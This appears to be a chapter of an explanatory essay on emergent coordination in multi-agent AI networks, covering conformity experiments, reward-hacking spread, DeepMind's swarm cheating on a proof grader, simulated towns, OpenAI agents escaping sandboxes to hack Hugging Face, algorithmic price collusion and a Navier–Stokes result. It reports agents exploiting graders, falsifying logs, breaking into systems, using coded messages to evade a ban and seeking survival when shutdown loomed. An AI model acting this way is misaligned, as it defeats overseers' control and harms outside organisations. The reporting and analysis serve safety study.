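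Researchers gave seven models memories of actions that had worked in the past, then tested them in 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated those actions even though they were now harmful. In one case, a medical agent told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. Without the memories, no model took the harmful actions. Because the researchers wrote the memories by hand, the experiment shows how much misleading experience can affect an agent but not how often agents acquire it.

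Some of the other evidence is weaker. On average, agents did something unsafe when handling tools they had made in 65.5% of tests, but they weren't compared with an earlier version of the agent, so they may have written insecure tools from the start.

The remedies helped only partly. When the researchers told the coding agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. The library network would have the same problem if its agents kept notes on which searches had lowered the uncertainty score.

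### Agreement without an instruction to agree

Agents in a group can also learn from one another. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) studied the simplest form of this, copying the majority. *Science Advances* published a version of the study in 2026.

Each group began with half its agents supporting one option and half the other. The options were arbitrary letters, such as k and z, so neither was better. A program picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of what the others supported, and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier turns and were not told to agree. The prompt called the other agents "friends", which could have encouraged agreement, but the most advanced models behaved almost identically when the researchers changed the wording.

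Let m be the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second. The probability that an agent chooses the first option is then roughly

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β is the "majority force", the strength of the pull towards the majority. Suppose 60% of the group supports the first option, so that m = 0.2. If β is 0.5, the next agent chooses that option 55% of the time, and the majority tends to shrink. If β is 1, the figure is 60% and the majority stays about the same. If β is 3, the figure is 77% and the majority grows. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest.

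Complete agreement requires a stronger force in a larger group. Even when all the others agree, an agent chooses the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents therefore has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time, and it can easily become unanimous only if that number is below about one, which means

β > ½ ln N.

With β = 2, a group of 50 has about one dissenter and will soon agree completely, while a group of 1,000 has about 20 dissenters and will almost certainly never reach full agreement.

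De Marzo and colleagues tested ten models. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. Most models followed the majority less strongly as groups got larger, which limited agreement to groups of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. At 1,000 agents, the largest size tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's tendency to follow the majority was still well above the level needed for agreement.

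These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the limits may not apply to newer ones. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), De Marzo and others found that the majority force in GPT-5 mini and two other recent models stayed level or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that the limits reflect how well a model reads a long list. A model can recognise a strong majority in a list of any length, but a narrow majority gets harder to recognise as the list grows. De Marzo and colleagues had tested the models on simple counting and found that length made no major difference, so it remains unclear what the limits measure.

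A group that agrees on k will usually return to k if someone changes a few agents' choices, which makes k an attractor. The agreement is a good example of self-organisation but weak evidence of a new goal, because each agent already tends to follow the majority and neither letter affects anything else the agents do. De Marzo says in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) that following the majority is only an ingredient of coordination. Following the majority doesn't require agents to divide work or reason about one another's intentions.

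The later study provides a more serious case, because it gave agents opinions that matter, on subjects such as environmental policy. Here each model also has a bias, h, towards one side:

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm + h) + 1].

In an invented example, let β = 2 and h = −0.3. An agent chooses the first position only 35% of the time when the group is evenly split, but 97% of the time when everyone else supports it. If chance gives that position an early lead, the group can settle on a view that every member would usually reject in an evenly split group. According to Dolan, groups of 50 often did this in the experiments, which covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. A few stubborn agents could also change a group's position, and the change lasted after the researchers removed them.

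This is the best experimental support so far for the view that a network can have a direction that none of its parts has. It resembles the hospital vote, in which the network approved a trial that every member opposed. But the agents could only state opinions, and List and Pettit's standard for group agency also requires that a group be able to act on its attitudes.

Other experiments suggest what determines the outcome. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed 12 agents of a larger model with 12 of a smaller one from the same family. The smaller model's agents moved most of the way to the larger model's choice, while the larger model's agents moved much less. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) simulated up to 10,000 agents and found that the pattern of connections between them didn't explain their final positions. With four of the eight models it tested, the group confidently adopted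 false claims. In the library network, a hospital that supplied the largest model might therefore have the most influence over which findings the map accepts. Rearranging the links between agents might not correct a mistake.

### DeepMind's hundred mathematicians

Agents given real work can also disagree about how to do it. On 3 September 2026 Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. The fullest press account is The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The researchers asked 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in a language that a computer can check. They told the agents to collaborate and gave them a public message board, private messages and a shared library, to which the system automatically added every accepted proof. They also forbade cheating and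 warned that they would detect it.

After 57 minutes the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent, stuck on a problem, found a flaw in the grading program that let false proofs pass. The system put its false proofs in the library, where other agents found them and learned the method. Less than half an hour later, the grading program had accepted false proofs of all 34 remaining problems.

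Nine of the hundred agents ignored the rule, and another five began to cheat after first refusing. One of these five decided that the warning was a bluff, because others had cheated and nothing had happened to them. Another 24 objected, and 62 never noticed the method and went on trying to prove the conjectures. Of the 38 agents that noticed it, 14 (about 37%) cheated. Most didn't, although The Next Web concludes that the instruction not to cheat failed entirely.

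The objectors organised themselves. One checked the library, worked out what had happened and alerted three others. Another confirmed that the flaw was real, declined to exploit it, warned everyone on the public board and filed a report. Some called for a boycott or asked the organisers to cancel the cheats' credit and reopen the problems. They sent complaints through a channel they believed reached the organisers, but nobody monitored it during the run.

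The cheating was a new way to pursue an assigned goal, getting proofs accepted. The resistance is harder to classify. Each agent had instructions not to cheat, but none had instructions to stop others from cheating, so stopping them looks like a new goal. It may be the clearest one in any of these experiments.

The protests may have more ordinary explanations, however. Each problem closed as soon as the grader accepted a proof, so the cheats were taking away problems that the honest agents could have solved. The researchers could test this explanation by leaving problems open after each false proof. If the objectors still protested, they would be acting on more than their own chances of success. At least one agent also guessed that its behaviour was being tested, which could have affected what it did.

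DeepMind's researchers concluded that developers should give agents channels that people can monitor, because agents without legitimate channels will create hidden ones. The Indian Express reports that they also recommended rules that agents help to make, with penalties that increase for repeated offences. The cheating spread through an open library, which also allowed other agents to discover it.

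### How cheating spreads

The DeepMind study couldn't separate the effect of seeing a cheat from the effects of the shrinking pool of problems. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested the first effect directly in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the program's tests was faulty, and only a forbidden cheat could pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

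These figures come from several of the experiments:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

In teams whose shared record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, with no example to copy and despite a rule against cheating. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which described the system as accepting code that passes the visible tests. When he gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated after he removed it from their instructions.

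Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Warnings worked much less well when a cheat was labelled as accepted in the record. In that case 82% of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. This may help explain why the objectors in DeepMind's experiment couldn't stop the false proofs, which the grader had already accepted.

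The results varied a lot between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so this doesn't show that one company's models are always more honest.

Cheating sometimes carried over to new work. When agents continued to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on it, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. In the large networks, every agent followed the rule on the second problem. The agents seem to have learned a method, and perhaps that it was permitted, but they didn't reliably acquire a lasting goal of cheating.

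For the library network, these results suggest that marking bad work as rejected isn't enough. If an agent gets a better score by merging contradictory trials, the operators should remove its work from the shared record before other agents can copy it.

### Simulated towns

A simulation by the company Emergence produced more dramatic stories but weaker evidence. Over 16 days, the company ran seven copies of a simulated town with agents based on different models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It gave each agent a name, a personality, a role and an overall goal. It also introduced shocks, such as a false report that human lawmakers were about to shut down the agents' world.

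Emergence reports that agents lied, stole and voted to "kill" one of them. When they believed people might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive. In the town run by Claude, agents decided that the quickest way to develop their economy was to contact outsiders, which the researchers had forbidden. They stopped using the word "contact" and kept pursuing the idea in coded messages. The agents' language also changed in every town. GPT-5.5 agents shortened their messages and dropped grammar, while Gemini 3.5 Flash agents became wordier and used more jargon.

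The company's chief executive, Satya Nitta, sees serious evidence of deception. The coded messages do suggest that agents were avoiding a restriction, but outside contact was a new means of developing the economy. The agents' language may have changed simply because they read one another's messages all day and copied and exaggerated a style. With so few towns, the effects of the model, the shocks and chance are hard to separate. The company also wrote the agents' characters and goals, which partly explains the drama.

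### How much of the teamwork people taught

When hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, they formed teams and divided up the work without being prompted to. Understanding AI, drawing on interviews with the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, attributes this seemingly spontaneous organisation to training. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models among other agents, gives them tools to exchange messages, and encourages them to achieve objectives together.

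Brown described this as very difficult. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents interrupted them. As late as June 2025, he compared AI systems to cavemen because the systems worked in isolation. By his account, the agents' ability to work as a team came partly from training, even though nobody told them to form those particular teams.

Agents can also specialise in response to rewards, without anyone assigning them roles. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes an artificial market in which agents bid for the chance to act and earn or lose virtual money according to what they contribute. Over time the agents developed different roles, and in several tasks a group of weaker agents did better than one more powerful system. The market had no central controller, but people designed it and chose what it rewarded. Someone who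 saw only the resulting division of labour might easily think the agents had planned it.

De Marzo's older models already followed majorities when Brown was still describing AI systems as isolated, so that tendency probably has a source other than this kind of training, such as the human writing that models learn from. Training agents to cooperate also doesn't determine what they will cooperate on. DeepMind told all its agents to collaborate, and some used the shared library to spread a cheat while others used it to expose one.

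A fair test would give the same group task to two versions of a model, trained identically except that one trained alone and the other among other agents. If only the second version formed teams, its teamwork would be largely taught. If both versions organised against a cheat, something other than training in a group would have to explain it, perhaps what the model had learned about honesty. The hospitals in the library network couldn't run this test if they rented their agents from an AI company. Even if they read every instruction they had given the agents, they wouldn't know which habits the agents had already learned in training.

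## Whether people would notice

The hospitals might still notice a new goal from the network's behaviour, even if they couldn't tell what its agents had learned in training. They could miss it if nobody was looking at the network as a whole, if the behaviour looked normal, or if the network concealed it.

Each hospital might check its own agents and find no fault, even though all the agents together were keeping contradictory trials off the map. A gradual shift of attention towards one company's drugs might look like an ordinary change in what researchers publish. An agent might also log a search that it never made. Comparing logs between hospitals could expose the missing trials, but detecting a false log entry would require a record that agents can't edit.

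### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence comes from OpenAI, whose agents in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. The other main account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Two METR researchers wrote it with one from the AI safety group Redwood Research.

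The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into software through one specified flaw. OpenAI gave each agent its own isolated environment and intended the agents to have no contact with one another. But agents used flaws in shared software to reach the internet, and some later falsified parts of their own activity records.

The messages had begun two months earlier, during training. On 12 May an agent needed a protein file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in a store of software packages that many agents shared: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this the next day and started to write their own. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents getting onto the internet without permission.

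Staff saw the first signs within about two weeks, but the agents carried on. On 27 June a security tool detected an agent scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The activity may have seemed less serious because a hacking test produces a lot of activity that would be alarming anywhere else.

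On 4 July the agents sent so much traffic that the store crashed. Staff who came to repair it found that agents had taken administrator control of it nine days earlier. The staff replaced the store, which erased the messages, and fixed the flaws they knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July.

By the next day agents were leaving messages in the new store. One of them, which called itself PHASEONE10841, had concluded its task was impossible and asked for ideas. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board it had started. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July.

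Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July an alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI's staff to another break-in, into OpenAI's own systems, and they began to stop the tests. The next day they found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. It had already cancelled two of them because of the break-in it had announced. Willison points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident.

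That discovery came 69 days after the first message. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI also failed to consider the signs together. Different people had seen the message board, the internet access and the stolen administrator rights, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't understand how important the agents' messages were.

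Checking the agents' records might not have been very hard. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July. If there were 30,000, the 1,200 on the message board made up 4% of them, and someone who read the records of 50 agents chosen at random would have had an 87% chance (1 − 0.96⁵⁰) of finding at least one from the board. The records are far too long for a person to read many of them, but OpenAI already offered its customers an AI reviewer that checks agents' actions. The company later tried this reviewer on some of the records and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

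According to a New York Times investigation, republished by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the break-in to warn that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time.

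### What the agents were trying to do

The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete. No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

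To pass, an agent had to hand in a "flag", a piece of data that served as proof of the break-in. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they believed that the scorer would check their records and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face to get around this check. METR understands that OpenAI hadn't turned on any such check, so the agents could have handed in their flags on the first night and passed.

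METR used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. An agent could have several motives. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who had a similar impression from the other side of the attack. He said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious as it mapped out what it could do.

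All this looks like a new means to an assigned goal, as the cheating in DeepMind's experiment was. But the group also did things that are harder to explain as 1,200 separate attempts to pass a test. One agent with plenty of computing time left took over PHASEONE10841's notes and gave out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it, directly or through others. Some agents ended their own runs early so the rest could learn what the scorer did next. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it.

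The goal "find a cheat that works for everyone", which nobody at OpenAI had set, therefore predicts the group's behaviour better than "pass your own test" does. By the standard that Jørgensen and colleagues use, this is some evidence of a collective agent. But many of the agents that sacrificed themselves thought they had already failed, because they had seen a flag too early and expected the scorer to disqualify them, which weakens this evidence. One agent with a lot of time left hesitated before agreeing, and reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." A better test would be whether agents with a good chance of passing also gave up that chance for the group.

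### What the investigators couldn't check

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. METR found no instance of the model lying, but says it can't rule it out.

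METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled ones METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information before publication. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal start as 26 June, but nearly all the records it read were from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the messages in May or OpenAI's response. The evidence about what the agents did in July therefore comes from both outsiders and OpenAI, but the account of when OpenAI's staff first noticed comes almost entirely from the company.

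### Whether the agents were hiding

METR found false entries in about 7% of the records, all of them small and obvious tests. The agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, and they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). The worst example it gives is an agent that submitted a malicious software change with a misleading description.

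The agents also made little effort to hide their reasoning. They wrote openly about cheating in the notes a model produces as it works through a problem, which OpenAI could read. When the company later reviewed the notes from training, it found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that led to the main model in the attack. OpenAI already had this evidence, so in this respect the agents went unnoticed mainly because nobody had looked for it.

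People rely on the same records as the scorer does. If the library network's agents falsified their logs to get a better score, the librarians would read false logs too, even though no agent meant to deceive them.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, had expected this kind of trouble. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), she argued that if developers reward a capable model for results that look good, it will learn to do whatever scores well, including deceiving its judges when that works. If people punish the deception they catch, the model may learn to deceive them more carefully.

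The incident partly supports her. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes cheated in training and received a reward for it, which made them more likely to cheat again. One agent had to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it exactly and got a good score.

Others disagree about what training like this produces. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that rewards strengthen whatever habits led to them, and that a model needn't end up wanting the reward itself. On his account, the agents may have learned to be persistent and to probe their surroundings without coming to care about scores in general. Their interest in the scorer doesn't settle this, because their instructions told them what would count as a pass. A useful test would be to give agents an impossible task, tell them truthfully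 that nobody will score it, and see whether they still study the scorer.

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told the New York Times that the problem was in some sense specific to OpenAI, which he accused of poor security and sloppy training, though he thought other companies were not much better. Computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in the Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’*, sees it as one of several events in which people have already lost control. The attack does seem to have been unusually large, but Google, Meta and Anthropic have also reported break-ins by test agents.

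A later case comes closer to hiding something from people. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to someone with no right to see it. The agent never ran the scripts. OpenAI suspects, but isn't certain, that training meant to help models resist malicious instructions led the agent to write them.

### Prices that nobody agreed on

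The best-studied example of unnoticed coordination is between the programs that many shops and petrol stations use to set their prices. If two of these programs learn to keep prices high, nothing is concealed, but each price looks normal and there are no messages to intercept.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed in a simulation how this can happen. Each of two competing firms has a program that looks at s, the prices both firms charged last time, and chooses a new price p. It keeps an estimate Q(s, p) of the profit that this choice will bring in the long run, and updates the estimate after each round:

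Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, p′)].

Here π is the profit the firm has just made, s′ is the new pair of prices, and the "max" picks the best price p′ for the next round. The number δ is the weight the program gives to the future, and α is how fast it learns. At first the program tries many prices at random, but later it nearly always charges the price with the highest estimate. The programs can't communicate, and nobody tells them to cooperate.

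The researchers measured the result on a scale that runs from ordinary competition to perfect cooperation:

Δ = (profit made − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

If each firm would make £100 a day by competing and £200 by acting with the other as a single company, a profit of £180 gives Δ = 80%. The programs typically reached 70% to 90%.

Calvano and colleagues then tested the system by disturbing it, as the operators of the library network should. They forced one program to cut its price. The other program cut its price too, and over the next few rounds both prices rose to roughly their earlier levels.

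An invented example shows why such a response would keep prices high. A station makes £10 an hour when both stations charge the high price. If it undercuts its rival, it makes £15 for one hour, but then the rival cuts its price too and both make £5 an hour for the next five. The station ends up with £40 over six hours instead of £60. An observer could predict what the pair will do by assuming that its goal is to keep both prices high, although each program's only goal is its own firm's profit.

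Whether this happens in real markets is harder to establish, because firms rarely announce which software they use. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public database. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017. The economists treated a station as having adopted the software if its habits changed abruptly, for instance if it began to change prices more often or respond faster to a rival.

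Among stations that adopted the software, margins rose by about 9% on average for those with competitors nearby and didn't rise for those without. In local markets with two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software, but rose by about 28% if both did. The rise began about a year after both had adopted it, which would fit programs that needed time to learn.

Stations without competitors showed no effect, which matters because software that only predicted demand better should have helped them too. But the economists had to infer which stations used the software, and stations that adopt it may differ from others in ways that also affect margins. They tried to correct for these differences using adoption decisions made by each brand's head office. They also couldn't see inside the programs, so they couldn't rule out that a supplier had designed its software to avoid price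 wars, in which case people had set the goal.

There is also a dispute about the simulations, because some apparent cooperation may really be a failure to learn. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing*, found that programs can end up close to monopoly prices even when they give no weight to future profits. A threat of punishment can't deter such a program, but it may have stopped trying lower prices before learning that they would be more profitable. When the programs also calculated what they would have earned at other prices, they set competitive prices.

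Another problem is speed, because Calvano's programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. A station that changed its price ten times a day would take a century to get through 365,000. Firms could train their programs in a simulation first, but nobody has shown that the German stations did so. The simulations show that high prices can arise without an agreement, and the German data suggest that margins rose when rivals both used software, but it is still a guess that the same process was behind both.

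### How long it took

Several other cases came to light after the Hugging Face incident. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts in May and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers. OpenAI had already disclosed part of this, but the probing seemed to go further than its report described, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April.

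| What happened | When it began | Who noticed, and when | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents left one another messages | 12 May 2026 | An OpenAI team, about 26 May | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI's agents took control of the package store | 26 June 2026 | OpenAI's responders, 5 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face, by 13 July | 2 days |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | OpenAI, 20 July | 9 days |
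| OpenAI's agents probed Hugging Face from other people's accounts | 13 May 2026 | An outside researcher, September | About 4 months |
| Anthropic's agents breached three organisations | April 2026 | Anthropic, by 30 July at the latest | Up to 4 months |
| Margins rose at German petrol stations | About 2018 | Economists, 2020 | About 2 years |

In one of the Anthropic breaches, an agent published a malicious software package that ran on 15 computers. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that the public package index removed it after about an hour. Detection can therefore be quick when the behaviour sets off an outsider's defences, but it can also be much slower. Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reports that two incidents the company rated "critical" came to light only months later.

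An optimist can point out that people discovered the worst attack within days and its cause within weeks. The agents didn't keep their access to Hugging Face, and they left enough evidence for outsiders to reconstruct most of what they had done. OpenAI has also begun to publish reports of incidents regularly. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first reports under its new disclosure rules.

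But the discoveries depended heavily on side effects and on other people. OpenAI's staff found the stolen administrator rights because the agents had crashed the store. If the agents had sent fewer messages, the store might have kept running. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face because Hugging Face had already found the break-in. Two people familiar with another case told Reuters that OpenAI's employees realised their agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of shared software, only after an outside group, the Nightingale Collective, found the activity.

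Outsiders can do this only if they have access. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, including Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the investigation. Korbak says the company told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI says all three broke its rules on handling information, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since agreed to give METR and three other organisations what it calls "deep access" to its models and records. The article also reports a lawsuit in which California's attorney general counts Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that show a loss of control.

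### What the known cases leave out

A list of the incidents people noticed can't show how many they missed. Suppose people notice half of all incidents after a week and never notice the rest. Every incident on the list would then have taken a week to notice, and the list would look reassuring even though it left out half the incidents.

Biologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method could give a rough figure for incidents if two groups searched separately. If one group finds n₁, the other finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

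N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose a company finds 20 incidents, outside researchers find 10, and five are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 10 / 5 = 40. Together they have found 25 different incidents, so about 15 would still be undetected.

The estimate is only reliable if the two searches are independent and every incident is about equally easy to find. Incidents that cause crashes are easy for everyone to find, which makes the lists overlap more and the estimate too low. An incident that neither group could detect would not affect the estimate. For example, anyone who searched only for break-ins would have missed high petrol prices.

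The library network's neglect of certain journals would resemble the petrol prices more than the attack on Hugging Face. It wouldn't crash servers or steal passwords, and journals have no security teams to notice when agents stop reading them. The cardiologist who couldn't find her own trial already knew it should have been on the map, but most people affected by the network wouldn't know what was missing.

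## What such networks could do for people, and to them

Patients may gain a great deal from what such networks find, even if they never learn what the networks left out. So far, the best evidence that thousands of agents can discover something valuable together comes from mathematics, where a program can check an answer without waiting for a clinical trial.

### Ten thousand agents and a spinning fluid

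The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth. If it doesn't, the equations have a "blow-up", in which the speed grows without limit in a finite time. Real water can't move infinitely fast, so a blow-up would mean that the equations had stopped describing it. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered a million dollars for an answer either way.

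On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that a group of about 10,000 agents had found a blow-up. If u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure and f an outside force such as stirring, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = Δu − ∇p + f.

The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The right side adds up the effects of friction, pressure and the outside force. OpenAI claims that the fluid's speed can grow without limit even if the fluid starts at rest, the force stays smooth and the energy stays finite.

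Two mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai have since explained how this works. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, construct a vortex that shrinks and spins faster and faster. On its own, this vortex would need an outside force that also became infinite, which would defeat the purpose. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, therefore add small, rapid pulses inside the fluid. On average, the pulses carry momentum to where the vortex needs it, and further corrections remove the errors they introduce until only a smooth force remains. If the blow-up comes at time t = 1, the top speed just before it is at least

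c / (1 − t)^((1 + δ)/2),

where c is a positive constant and δ is a positive number below 1/200. Each time the remaining time shrinks by a factor of 100, this minimum speed grows about tenfold.

The agents organised themselves only in part. OpenAI's staff asked some groups to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to find a case where they don't. Agents within a group could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, staff moved agents over from other problems and showed them the solution. Staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect each group's best ideas for new prompts. One group had a proof after about 88 hours and 2.7 million messages. The model GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to produce and check a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step.

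The work may not have needed so many agents. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted by Understanding AI, gives the teamwork less than 10% of the credit and says the company has a very powerful model. He thinks 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hasn't tested this because running thousands of agents is so expensive.

A rough rule from economics is that N agents working together progress about N^λ times as fast as one, where λ is 1 if they never get in each other's way and smaller if they do. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups running GPT-5.6 Sol. If the same range held for OpenAI's newer model, 1,000 agents would have needed 12 to 18 days rather than under four, and a single agent would have needed between one and six years.

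On this estimate, the group mainly saved time. Anthropic's tests also suggest this, since 10 or 30 agents caught up with 100 when given more time. But researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, found one task that a team could complete but a single agent never did.

Saving time is especially useful where people know how to proceed but too few are doing the work. In October, OpenAI announced that one of its models had put Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, on a firm mathematical footing. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". Medicine probably has many projects that are unfinished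 for the same reason.

### What outsiders had checked by December 2026

The evidence is strong for the Navier–Stokes theorem but weaker for its written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found that they don't match. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. For another estimate, both the result and the argument differ. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but argue that it can't show that the paper is correct. They don't claim that the paper is wrong.

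They demonstrate the problem with a school-level example. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof of this, which wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the result, but someone who saw only that might have gone on trusting the false proof.

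OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Lei and Ren's papers are the most detailed outside account of the written argument. They replace some of its steps and run to more than 280 pages, compared with 166 in the original. They are recent preprints, so other specialists may still find errors.

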